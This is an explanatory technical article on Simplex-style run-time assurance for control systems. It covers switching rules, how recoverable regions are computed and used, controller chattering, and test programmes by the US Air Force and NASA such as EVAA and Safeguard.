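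Which design is more reliable depends on *kCt*/*E*. At 0.01, the single program has a reliability of about 0.990 and the three versions about 0.997, so voting is better. The two designs are equal at about 0.045, where a single program fails about 4.4% of the time. Foo's summary is that the single version does better "nearly all the time", but designers of life-critical systems need failure rates far below 4.4%, where the formula favours voting by a wide margin if failures are independent. An objection to voting in that range has to rest on evidence that failures are not independent, such as Knight and Leveson's, whose programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicted. Sha acknowledged that independence is hard to achieve in practice.

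Simplex allocates development effort differently, by making the second program much simpler than the first. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, uses power steering as an example. The driver must be able to steer even if the power fails, so the car needs a mechanical backup. Because the backup only has to meet this critical requirement, not make steering easy, it can be simple, and modest effort can make it very reliable.

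The table applies the formula to four ways of allocating the same total effort. The last row assumes that the backup is a tenth as complex as the main program and gets half the effort.

| Design | Chance of failure if *kCt*/*E* = 0.1 | Chance of failure if *kCt*/*E* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Three versions with a majority vote | 16.7% | 0.26% |
| Recovery block with three versions and a perfect acceptance test | 1.7% | 0.0026% |
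| Full program with a simple backup and a perfect switch | 0.36% | 0.0040% |

The simple backup does better than one program and the majority vote in both columns. The recovery block does slightly better than the simple backup in the second column, but it needs a perfect acceptance test, which is very hard to write for flight control. Simplex does not need one, though the calculation leaves out the effort of building its switch and the chance that the switch fails.

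Sha's two subsystems follow the same division of effort. The high-assurance subsystem uses well-understood control methods, a minimal operating system and simple fault-tolerant hardware, and its designers give up performance to keep the plant stable over as wide a range as possible. The high-performance subsystem can use ordinary industrial hardware and control methods that are difficult to verify. Foo gives neural networks as an example of such a method, so Simplex allowed for learned controllers by 2001, although the project began with upgrades.

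Foo also reports that the high-performance controller generally has a smaller stability envelope than the fallback, so the fallback should not restrict it. The AFTI/F-16 was an exception, because its main system could take the aircraft into states from which the backup probably could not recover.

### Sorting and the three conditions

The 2001 article contains an earlier version of Sha's sorting example. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. It is easy to verify but slow, and a badly ordered list of a million items can require about 500 billion comparisons. Quick sort usually needs only tens of millions, but in this example nobody has managed to verify it. Sha therefore runs quick sort first and passes its output to bubble sort. If quick sort has sorted the list correctly, bubble sort needs only one pass to confirm the order,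 which adds about a million comparisons. If some items are out of place, bubble sort corrects them.

This arrangement fails if quick sort loses an item, because bubble sort only puts the remaining items in order, or if quick sort never finishes, because bubble sort then never starts. The 2008 version fixes the first problem by restricting what the fast program can do to the list, and the second by setting a timer. Sha also put the two programs in separate virtual machines, which keep their memory apart, and noted that even a person could do the fast sorting.

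This version also illustrates Sha's three conditions for using an unverified component safely:

- **Protection:** the separate virtual machines and the restricted access to the list prevent the fast program from corrupting bubble sort.
- **Timeliness:** the timer ensures that bubble sort gets its turn, though a controller for a moving plant also has to finish before the plant becomes unrecoverable.
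- **Fault tolerance:** verifying bubble sort's code would not be enough if the computer running it could fail.

The original Simplex design did not meet all three conditions by itself. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee depends on the safety controller and decision module executing correctly. If both run on the same computer as the complex controller, a fault in the operating system can disable all of them together. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, moved the trusted parts to separate hardware, though their aim was to make such systems more secure against attacks like the Stuxnet worm.

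## How does the switch know when to take over?

At each check, the switch compares the system's state with a set of recoverable states, and finding that set is the hard part. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) point out in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* that a switch can easily be made safe by never letting the advanced controller act, but that makes the advanced controller useless. Engineers therefore want a recoverable region that they can trust and that is not much smaller than the true one.

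### The rule and its proof

Let *x* be the plant's state, *C* the constraint set and *R* the recoverable region. *R* lies inside *C* and is forward invariant under the baseline controller. For a command *u*, let Reach(*x*, *u*) be the set of states the plant could pass through before the next check if the switch accepted *u*. With a perfect model, these states form a single path, but gusts of wind or an imprecise model turn it into a bundle of paths.

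At each check, the switch applies this rule to the advanced controller's command *u*:

- If Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*, the switch passes *u* to the plant.
- Otherwise, the baseline controller acts until the next check.

If the plant is in *R* when the system starts, it stays in *R* forever. The proof is by induction from each check to the next.

The plant is in *R* at the first check by assumption. If it is in *R* at check *k*, it stays there through check *k* + 1, because an accepted command has passed the test Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*, and after a rejected command, forward invariance keeps the plant in *R*. Since *R* lies inside *C*, the plant never breaks a safety rule.

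Hobbs and colleagues prove a simpler version in which the model jumps from one check to the next, so the switch has to test only one predicted state. A real plant moves between checks and could leave *R* and return before the next check, so the rule has to cover the whole interval.

The baseline controller's forward invariance must also hold under the same disturbances that the prediction allows for.

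### The car as a calculation

Suppose a slow car is approaching a wall. Its position *x*, in metres, is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, and its speed towards the wall is *v* metres per second. A controller can choose any acceleration *a* between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. The baseline controller always chooses −1, which brakes the car to a stop and then backs it away.

At full braking, a car moving at speed *v* travels *v*²/2 metres before it stops, and it has −*x* metres available. For *v* > 0, the state is therefore recoverable if

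*h* = −2*x* − *v*² ≥ 0

Half of *h* is the distance that would be left between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. A stationary or reversing car is recoverable anywhere in front of the wall.

The switch checks every half second, and the advanced controller commands full acceleration every time. The car starts 8 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | *h* now | *h* at next check if the car accelerates | Decision |
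|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 | Accept |
| 0.5 | −6.375 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −7 | Brake |
| 1 | −4.75 | 3 | 0.5 | −6 | Brake |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | |

At −6.375 metres, another half second of acceleration would take the car to −4.5 metres at 4 metres per second. It would then need 8 metres to stop. The switch brakes instead, and the car stops 25 centimetres from the wall. If the switch had waited until the car was outside the region, it would have hit the wall at about 2.6 metres per second despite braking all the way.

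While the car moves forward, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *a*), which is never positive. This means *h* is lowest at the end of each interval, so the switch needs to test only that state. Under full braking, the rate is zero, which is why *h* stays at 0.5 in the table. The zero rate also means that the region is forward invariant under full braking. By Nagumo's theorem, given some smoothness conditions, a region defined by *h* ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if *h* is not falling anywhere on the boundary *h* = 0.

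A cheaper switch looks only at the present state. It gives the baseline controller control when *h* falls to some positive margin ε:

*h*(*x*) ≤ ε

Hobbs and colleagues print this inequality backwards but explain it correctly. The margin must cover the worst command the advanced controller could give before the next check. For the car, that is full acceleration, which reduces *h* by 2*v* + 0.5 in half a second. At 3.5 metres per second, ε must be 7.5, so the baseline controller takes over whenever an emergency stop would leave less than 3.75 metres to spare.

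This is safe but stricter than necessary. At −6.375 metres, the switch that needs less computation would reject every command. A switch that checked the actual command could accept braking at nine-tenths of full strength, which leaves *h* at about 0.17 after half a second.

No controller can stop the car faster than full braking, so the baseline controller's recoverable region is as large as any controller's could be. Control theorists call this largest possible safe set the *viability kernel*. Most baseline controllers have a smaller region. Hobbs and colleagues give an example that describes a craft moving at a constant speed of 1 near a wall, with a baseline controller that always turns the same way. Its recoverable region is

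*x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 1 + sin *x*<sub>2</sub>

where *x*<sub>1</sub> is the distance from the wall and *x*<sub>2</sub> is the heading. A craft flying straight at the wall needs one turning radius of space. If it is flying parallel to the wall, it needs two radii if the turn first takes it towards the wall and none if the turn takes it away. A baseline controller that could turn either way would have a larger region, but engineers would have to verify how it chose.

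### Lyapunov functions and ellipsoids

The formula for the car comes from school mechanics, but most plants have no such formula. Fici (2026), working on a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, writes that the corresponding regions for nonlinear systems with constraints are generally too irregular to derive exactly. Engineers have to approximate them.

The oldest method uses a *Lyapunov function*, which works somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the controller's target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the controller acts. If *V* is such a function for the baseline controller, a plant that starts with *V* ≤ 1 stays at *V* ≤ 1 under that controller, so these states form a forward-invariant region. If they also break no safety rule, the switch can use them as its recoverable region.

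Hobbs and colleagues work through an example with two state variables, a position *x*<sub>1</sub> and a velocity *x*<sub>2</sub>, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The baseline controller makes the acceleration equal to −*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the Lyapunov function is

*V* = 1.2*x*<sub>1</sub>² + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 1.1*x*<sub>2</sub>²

The derivative of *V* along the motion is −0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, but this function does not prove it.

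For a linear plant, a computer can find the baseline controller and the ellipse together. Bak and colleagues credit the method to Danbing Seto and Lui Sha's 1999 case study of the inverted pendulum. The plant's equation is *ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *ẋ* is the rate of change of the state and the matrices *A* and *B* describe the plant. The baseline controller is *u* = *Kx*, and the Lyapunov function is *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*. The computer must find matrices *K* and *P* for which *V* always falls and every state with *V* < 1 meets all the constraints.

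The unknowns *K* and *P* multiply each other, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. The standard remedy is to solve for *Q* = *P*⁻¹ and *Y* = *KQ* instead. *V* then always falls if

*AQ* + *QA*ᵀ + *BY* + *Y*ᵀ*B*ᵀ ≺ 0

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix is negative definite, the matrix equivalent of a negative number. The unknowns now appear only linearly, so this is a *linear matrix inequality*, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. A safety limit of the form *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ 1 becomes *a*ᵀ*Qa* ≤ 1, which is also linear in *Q*. Among all the solutions, the computer chooses the one with the largest ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in higher dimensions.

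At run time, the switch only has to multiply out *x*ᵀ*Px* and compare the result with 1. The price is a region that is too small, for three reasons:

- The method keeps the baseline controller's commands within the actuators' limits throughout the ellipsoid, although the controller could often recover while pushing as hard as the actuators allow.
- An ellipsoid cannot fill a region of another shape, and the fit gets worse as the number of state variables rises. A circle fills 79% of the square around it. A ball fills 31% of its box in four dimensions, but only 0.25% in ten.
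- The switch needs a margin inside the ellipsoid for the worst command, like the margin ε for the car.

Hobbs and colleagues note that when a plant's equations are polynomials, *sum-of-squares optimisation* can find more general Lyapunov functions automatically, but it requires a moderate to large amount of computation.

### Computing the region in advance

Another approach is to simulate the baseline controller from many starting states and record where it recovers. Bak and colleagues calculate that, for a plant with eleven state variables, trying 100 values of each would take 10²² simulations, or 317 million years at a microsecond each. A year of simulation at that speed would cover only about 17 values of each variable, or roughly one every 20 degrees for an angle. Even a completed grid of starting states would leave doubts about the states between its points, the accuracy of the simulations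 and when it is safe to stop each one.

Reachability analysis avoids the gaps by working with whole sets of states. Given a set of starting states, it computes a sequence of larger sets that together contain every path the plant could take. These sets also contain some states that the plant could never reach, so this *over-approximation* may make a safe controller look unsafe, but it cannot make an unsafe controller look safe.

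To show that the plant is safe for ever, and not just over the next ten seconds of computed paths, the analysis has to find a *fixpoint*, where the newest set lies entirely inside the sets already computed and going further would add nothing. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. Each step adds some error, so the sets may keep growing even though the real plant has settled down. Simple shapes such as boxes give loose sets and a small recoverable region. More complicated shapes fit better, but they make it harder to check whether one set contains another.

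They also take up a lot of memory. Bak and colleagues cite a biological model with nine variables, for which one tool produced about 300 kilobytes of output per time step of 0.001 units. An aircraft's switch would have to store and search such data for every region it might need.

Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the Simplex literature, including the original papers, for assuming a verified baseline controller and a correct switch.

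### Computing it while the plant runs

Bak, Taylor Johnson, Marco Caccamo and Sha combined an ellipsoid with run-time reachability analysis. They let the plant leave the ellipsoid as long as the analysis shows that the baseline controller will bring it back without breaking a constraint. Once the plant is back inside, the Lyapunov function guarantees its safety from then on, so the analysis has to cover only the return and needs no fixpoint.

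Existing tools were not built to run against a deadline, so the researchers wrote their own algorithm. It encloses the plant's possible states in a box. The user supplies a function that gives the fastest and slowest rate at which each variable can change anywhere in a given box. From these rates, the algorithm works out how far each face of the box could move in a short time, moves the faces that far, and repeats from the new box. When it reaches the end of the period, it starts again with steps half as long, which gives a tighter result. It keeps halving the steps until time runs out, and the switch uses the best result.

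Boxes don't fit a plant well when its variables change together, so each step adds states that the plant cannot reach. This error builds up quickly over long periods, but having a nearby ellipsoid to return to keeps the periods short.

Bak, Johnson and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a limit on how hard the cart could push. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015), they report that the advanced controller's usable region was 227% larger than with the ellipsoid alone. Their slides give 247% as the best possible improvement, estimated from simulations. A 2016 journal version with the same title says only that the region was "over twice as large", so 227% may be the ratio of the two sizes rather than the increase. Either way, the method found more than 90% of the region that the simulations showed to be recoverable.

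The journal version also reports running the algorithm on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are small chips built into machines. The researchers describe this as the first real-time computation of its kind on such hardware.

An algorithm that improves its answer until time runs out must still be guaranteed to produce a first answer in time. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) modifies an existing algorithm so that engineers can calculate an upper limit on its running time at a chosen level of precision. On an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor, the lowest limit was 32.861 milliseconds. That would fit into a 100-millisecond control cycle, but not into the 20-millisecond cycle of a controller that acts 50 times a second.

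Maderbacher and colleagues keep the results of their run-time proofs. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside the known recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over as usual. The system then tries to prove that the baseline controller would have been safe from the state the rejected command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state, and all the states the baseline controller would have passed through, to the region, and the switch will not interfere there again. If the proof fails, the system looks for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that would steer the plant back into the known region. Because the advanced controller tends to visit the same kinds of states, the system needs fewer new proofs over time. The researchers used the method on a simulated racing car.

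Their switch can also enforce some requirements with deadlines, such as "whenever A happens, B must follow within five seconds". A safety kernel cannot do this because it can only block commands.

### Simulating the recovery

A switch can also work without an explicit description of the region. At each check, it can simulate the baseline controller from the predicted state and see whether the plant recovers. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *implicit* check. A formula such as the car's *h* ≥ 0 gives an *explicit* check.

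A simulation has to end at some point, so the recovery must finish somewhere known to be safe for ever. Hobbs and colleagues call this a *backup set*. For a ground vehicle, it can be a state of rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, but it can fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. If φ(*i*; *x*) is the simulated state after *i* steps of the baseline controller from *x*, the switch accepts a predicted state when

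φ(*i*; *x*) ∈ *C* for *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1, and φ(*N*; *x*) ∈ *C*<sub>b</sub>

where *C*<sub>b</sub> is the backup set and *N* is the number of steps in the simulation.

The car's backup set contains every state in front of the wall in which the car is stationary or reversing. From −6.375 metres at 3.5 metres per second, braking in half-second steps takes the simulated car to −4.75 metres, then −3.375, and it stops at −0.25 on the seventh step, so the switch accepts the state. From −4.5 metres at 4 metres per second, the simulated car reaches −2.625 metres, then −1, and is 0.375 metres past the wall on the third step, so the switch rejects the state. Both decisions match those given by the formula.

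If the simulation covered only five steps, or 2.5 seconds, no car travelling faster than 2.5 metres per second could stop before it ended, and the switch would treat any such car as unrecoverable, even a kilometre from the wall. A longer simulation lets the switch accept more states, but it takes more computing time and becomes less accurate as small errors grow. The simulation also checks the constraints only at each step, so the plant might break one between steps. Engineers can allow for this by using shorter steps or tightening the constraints slightly.

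Hobbs and colleagues treat the choice between the two kinds of check largely as a question of when to do the computation. A larger backup set takes more effort to compute in advance but allows a shorter simulation. Explicit checks suit simple plants in a fixed environment. Simulating one recovery remains manageable even when there are far too many state variables to map the whole region. If an obstacle appears, the switch can include it in the next simulation, whereas a precomputed region might need to be computed again. Simulation also allows some designs to use an unverified baseline controller, since the switch checks each recovery before relying on it.

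A simple simulation follows only one path. To allow for disturbances, the switch has to compute every state the recovery could pass through, as Bak and colleagues do.

Both kinds of check can fail if the plant itself changes. Damaged wheels, for example, may increase the friction on a pendulum's cart until the old region is no longer valid. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a second condition for switching. A monitor estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model, and the baseline controller takes over if the estimate passes a threshold, even when the plant is well inside the region. The baseline controller keeps the damaged plant within a known distance of an ideal model, and *RSimplex* shrinks the region to allow for that distance. The method assumes that the sensors and actuators still work and that the maximum size of the disturbances is known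 in advance.

### Handing control back

The safety proof allows the switch to return control to the advanced controller at any check where that controller's command passes the test. An *unlatched* switch does so immediately. A *latched* switch leaves the baseline controller in charge until a separate release condition is met.

Without a latch, the switch can make the car repeatedly touch the wall and back away. When the car stops 25 centimetres from the wall, the advanced controller is still commanding full acceleration. Half a second of acceleration would leave *h* at exactly zero, so the switch accepts the command. At the next check, the baseline controller takes over and brakes, and the car comes to rest just touching the wall, which the rule *x* ≤ 0 permits. The baseline controller then backs the car away for half a second, the switch accepts the advanced controller's command again, and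 the car returns to where it first stopped. The cycle repeats every two seconds for as long as the advanced controller keeps commanding full acceleration.

Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*. It does not break the safety rule, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is *hysteresis*, using a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands near the edge of the region, though the switch would then have to test the blended command before applying it. Filters based on control barrier functions avoid the jump between the two controllers' commands by adjusting the command gradually.

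A latched switch must store which controller is active, because its decision depends on that as well as on the plant's state. The latch may release after a fixed time, when the plant reaches a particular state, or when a person approves. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Some designs require a supervised restart of the computer, which makes sense if the advanced controller is probably faulty.

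If the car's switch returns control only when the car is at least five metres from the wall, the cycle takes 14 seconds instead of two. The actuators will last longer, but the advanced controller will still drive at the wall each time it gets control. A release condition based only on the plant's state cannot fix a controller that keeps making the same mistake.

Switching back and forth can also drive the plant away from its target, even when both controllers are *stable*, meaning that each brings the plant to its target if left in charge. Kloos and Majumdar give an example in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*. The old controller moves the state around the target in a slowly shrinking circle, and the new one moves it in a slowly shrinking ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Moving from the narrow part of the ellipse to its far end almost doubles the distance from the target.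 If the switch then changes back to the old controller, the state keeps most of that distance as it circles to a position where the new controller can start it on a larger ellipse. In their simulation, a switch that checked only for safety sent the state hundreds of units from the target, while either controller alone kept it within about ten.

That switch never broke its safety rule, which restricted the commands at certain moments but did not limit the distance from the target. In a plant with a bounded recoverable region, the swings would grow until they reached the boundary, where the switch would stop them. The plant would be safe but might never settle at its target.

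Kloos and Majumdar restore stability by requiring enough time between switches on average. In suitable units, each change of controller can at most double the Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its target. The function then shrinks by about 2% per unit of time, so it takes ln 2/0.02, or about 34.7 units, to halve again. If the average time between switches is longer than that, the plant gets closer to its target overall. Safety can require a switch away from the new controller at any time, so the old controller stays in charge for longer to keep the average high enough.

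The wait greatly reduced the benefit of the upgrade. The new controller was in charge 75% of the time under the unstable switch but only 6% under the stable one. The 6% was about 80% of the maximum possible in this example for any switch with the same average waiting time. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a less cautious rule might also ensure stability. A designer who needs safety but not stability can omit the wait.

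## What did the Air Force and NASA programmes build and test?

The US Air Force became interested in switching between controllers because it expected testing to become unaffordable. Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, put testing at more than a third of a system's development cost and reported a forecast that future military programmes would need three times as many hours of it. A full test set-up, including simulators, engineers, building and electricity, cost about $21 a minute. By Storm's figures, more advanced controllers would double the cost of verification and validation for a single aircraft, and multiply it by two and a half when several aircraft work together.

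### CerTA FCS

Storm worked on CerTA FCS, an Air Force programme with Lockheed Martin that looked for cheaper ways to certify flight controls. The programme tried to find more errors at the design stage, when they cost a fifteenth as much to fix as during testing. It did not build a run-time switch.

The engineers used the flight control system of a representative drone, the Sea-Based Endurance UAV. It had three redundant channels and a control law that adapted to failures by re-estimating how the aircraft responded. They concentrated on the redundancy manager, which compares readings from three copies of each sensor and selects which to use. Lockheed Martin tested it on a rig, while the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied a *model checker*, a program that checks every state a design can reach for violations of a stated property. One part of the redundancy manager had about 60 trillion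 reachable states, which would take almost two years to test at a million per second.

The model checker found 12 errors among 62 properties. Testing took 60% of the combined effort and found none. Storm qualified this comparison because the demonstration did not include a comprehensive test programme. A full programme would probably have found three of the errors. Those it would have missed involved awkward timing, such as two sensors failing almost simultaneously. None of the 12 errors fell into the two severity grades that affect safety of flight.

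Model checking worked because the redundancy manager has a finite number of states. An adaptive control law works with continuous quantities, so the programme had to try theorem proving instead. Storm concluded that no single technique could certify advanced flight controls.

### The 2013 study

In their Air Force study, *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (2013), Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues considered it impossible to test every situation in advance for software that adapts or makes its own decisions. They listed problems that engineers could solve only during flight, including unexpected encounters with other vehicles and untested modes of operation. They proposed moving much of the burden of proof to a run-time monitor and a fallback.

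They trace the term "run-time assurance" to work in about 2002 by Lockheed Martin and Barron Associates, a small engineering company in Virginia. Barron's 2014 poster for the Air Force, *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, says that its engineers started with Simplex and names Sha, Krogh and Seto.

The study adds a delay to the switching rule. Let *T* be the reaction time, from the moment the monitor recognises that it must switch to the moment the baseline controller acts. Let *A*(*x*, *T*) be all the states the plant could reach from *x* in that time under the advanced controller. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while

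*A*(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *R*

where *R* is the recoverable region, and only while the monitor has detected no fault in the advanced controller.

Because of the delay, the switch must allow for commands it has not yet seen, which weakens one of the attractions of Simplex. If the switch always assumes the worst command, it takes over early. Clark and colleagues therefore list a model of the advanced controller, or a simplified version of one, among the things engineers need. If the switch relies on that model, the safety argument depends on it too.

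They also suggest enlarging the region with a separate *steering controller*, which could bring the plant back into *R* from some states outside it and hold it there until the baseline controller is ready. Barron's engineers had a similar component called a transition controller. Such a controller addresses the AFTI/F-16 engineers' worry about a simple backup taking over an aircraft in a difficult state.

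The monitor can itself cause delays, because collecting data from the software it watches takes computing time, but collecting less data may mean missing a fault. In 2013, no common framework for autonomous vehicles dealt with all of these problems.

### Barron's framework on a jet engine

Barron had already applied its framework to an automatic landing system under an Air Force contract. It then worked with NASA's Glenn Research Center on an experiment with a simulated jet engine. *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, by Wong, Schierman and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

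Engines have no sensor for thrust, so ordinary controllers regulate something related to it, such as the ratio of two engine pressures. NASA's advanced controller estimated thrust directly, using a model of the engine and a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that corrects a model's predictions with sensor readings. This approach accounts for engine wear and can save fuel. The baseline controller used the ordinary pressure-ratio design.

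The monitor checked the engine against fixed limits. For example, the fan had to turn at less than 4,200 revolutions a minute, and the high-pressure compressor had to stay at least 15% away from a stall, in which the airflow breaks down. The monitor could also check the *residuals*, the differences between the Kalman filter's estimates and the measured values, and switch if any exceeded 1%. Control returned to the advanced controller once the engine had stayed within all the limits for one second.

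In one test, the researchers made the fan-speed sensor read 500 revolutions a minute too low while the engine was in cruise. With the residual check off, the monitor switched to the baseline controller when the estimated stall margin fell too low. The margin recovered, the monitor switched back, and about a second later it switched to the baseline controller again. This cycle continued through most of the run and made the fan speed oscillate. With the residual check on, the baseline controller was active for most of the run, and the advanced controller regained control only twice. The sensor reading was still wrong when the engine's state looked healthy, so checking the advanced controller's estimates was a much better way to decide when to return control to it than checking the engine alone.

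The researchers also introduced two programming mistakes, each of which gradually reversed the sign of a term in the Kalman filter. The engine's own protection logic overrode the fuel flow at certain limits, and the monitor was supposed to act before that logic did.

| Mistake and flight phase | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correction term, take-off | Compressor pressure rose until the protection logic took over | Monitor switched early enough to avoid this |
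| Correction term, cruise | Protection logic alternated between minimum and maximum fuel flow, changing about every 10 seconds | Baseline controller took over for the rest of the run |
| Control-input term, take-off | Engine oscillated and the protection logic intervened | Baseline controller took over |
| Control-input term, cruise | Rapid oscillations in several measurements | Baseline controller took over for the rest of the run |

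The results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Wong and colleagues admit that ordinary checks would catch such obvious programming mistakes. They also spread the throttle's movement to take-off power over five seconds, because the 0.15 seconds a pilot may take always triggered the protection logic. The monitor raised two false alarms during take-off, before the programming mistakes had begun.

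Its design was also weaker in theory than the Simplex switch, because it compared present values with fixed limits and did not calculate whether the baseline controller could recover from those values. The heavy fan and compressor take time to change speed, and in many runs a value kept rising after the switch to the baseline controller and exceeded its limit. The monitor took its stall margin estimate from the Kalman filter, which was part of the advanced controller, so a fault in the filter could cause errors in both the monitor and the advanced controller.

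Barron's later Air Force project concerned groups of drones that divide up a surveillance mission, with unverified software at several levels, from mission planning down to the control surfaces. Each level could have its own monitor and fallback. To keep the analysis manageable, the engineers wrote a *contract* for every component, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For example, the guidance software is guaranteed to follow a path if the control laws beneath it keep the aircraft stable. A safe plan is harder to specify than a stable aircraft, and on the 2014 poster the guarantees and assumptions for mission planning are still marked "TBD". *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach for NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to the combined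 flight and engine controls of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

### Several monitors on one aircraft

Mark Skoog's team at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California designed the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) to help drones and light aircraft avoid the ground, other aircraft, bad weather and forbidden airspace, sometimes all at once. The project grew out of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, on which Skoog had worked.

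EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog explained that a single monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it monitored. Small monitors are easier to verify, and engineers can add them one at a time. Skoog's team used the same collision avoidance code for terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace boundaries, so a new monitor might need only a few extra lines. But a mistake in the shared code could affect all of these monitors.

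Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe other changes to the usual design, which the FAA and industry had by then standardised. An *integrity manager* checks whether the sensors and the monitors themselves are working properly, and a second switch selects the response when they are not. The monitors request a manoeuvre rather than moving the control surfaces themselves, and another component translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot. This makes EVAA easier to fit to different aircraft, but the autopilot becomes part of the fallback, so it must be trustworthy too.

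### When monitors disagree

Suppose a drone is flying towards a hill with another aircraft on its left. The ground monitor would turn the drone left, and the traffic monitor would turn it right, where the hill is higher. This conflict does not arise in a Simplex switch, which has only one baseline controller to fall back on.

EVAA chooses between monitors by comparing consequences. Each monitor calculates how bad the outcome would be if it did not get control, using a replaceable set of weights called the rules of behaviour. A component called the Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest figure. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put human safety above property and property above the mission. If the rules scored a collision with a piloted aircraft at 100 and the loss of the drone at 10, the traffic monitor would get control,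 even if its turn wrecked the drone on the hill.

The Moral Compass performs a simple task and its choice is predictable, which helps with certification. The difficult judgements are in setting the weights, which Skoog's team left to regulators or whoever else has authority over the airspace. The rules could change as an aircraft flew from open country into a city.

However, the method does not preserve the Simplex guarantee. Let *R*<sub>1</sub> be the recoverable region for the ground monitor's manoeuvre and *R*<sub>2</sub> the one for the traffic monitor's. A drone inside both regions can escape either hazard, but each region is forward invariant only under its own manoeuvre. Once the ground monitor takes control, the drone stays in *R*<sub>1</sub> but may leave *R*<sub>2</sub>, so verifying each monitor separately does not show that the drone is safe from both hazards. Engineers could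 restore the guarantee by finding a region where a single recovery strategy keeps the drone safe from all hazards, but computing it would bring back much of the complexity that Skoog wanted to avoid.

Sharing information between monitors can help, but Skoog's team deliberately began without it to see how independent monitors would interact. A diagram in Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* shows that the next version would also pass on which manoeuvres were not viable, ordered by consequence. The software could then look for a climb that avoided both the hill and the aircraft.

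The first version began flying on a small drone in May 2017. In one demonstration with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, control passed between the route-following software, the boundary monitor and the ground monitor. The team planned to fly the second version on a 120-pound drone, first with a pilot triggering the manoeuvres and later with the monitors acting by themselves. The team could not complete those flights because of the pandemic and moved to simulators. NASA reported that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards under consideration for small drones, and that its forced-landing function did at least as well as human pilots in rural and wilderness areas. NASA's summary gives no figures for either result.

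Skoog later took the design to industry. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes flights that Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous military aircraft, carried out with a firm that Skoog leads. In August 2025 Shield AI's software steered a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the ground monitor intervened. In November a light aircraft flew with both a ground monitor and a monitor that keeps it well clear of traffic. When it was caught between terrain and an aircraft on its right, it turned left and climbed. This is a developer's account of a few planned scenarios. In the November scenario a single manoeuvre could avoid both hazards, so it did not test what happens when no such manoeuvre exists.

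### Safeguard, Copilot and Langley's risk monitor

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a much narrower system called Safeguard, a small device that a drone carries to enforce a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around an area the drone must stay inside or outside. Safeguard operates and finds its position independently of the autopilot, so an autopilot fault should not disable it. It gives a warning as the drone approaches the boundary. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors.

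In Simplex terms, Safeguard's baseline controller is cutting the power and letting the drone fall. A falling drone still travels forward, so Safeguard has to predict where it would land and cut the power while that point is inside the boundary. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the drone would land inside the boundary. This fallback is so simple that it leaves almost no room for programming mistakes, but it protects only people outside the boundary, since the drone could still hit someone inside.

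Langley researchers developed Copilot, a language for writing monitors, with the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace. An engineer writes a condition on a series of sampled values, such as "airspeed has been too low for three samples in a row". Copilot turns this into a C program that uses a fixed amount of memory and runs in a predictable time, so the monitor is less likely to delay the software around it. In case studies, Copilot's developers used such monitors to detect software and hardware faults on an aircraft and to check messages between aircraft and the ground. A monitor can call a recovery routine, but engineers have to write that routine and work out when it must start.

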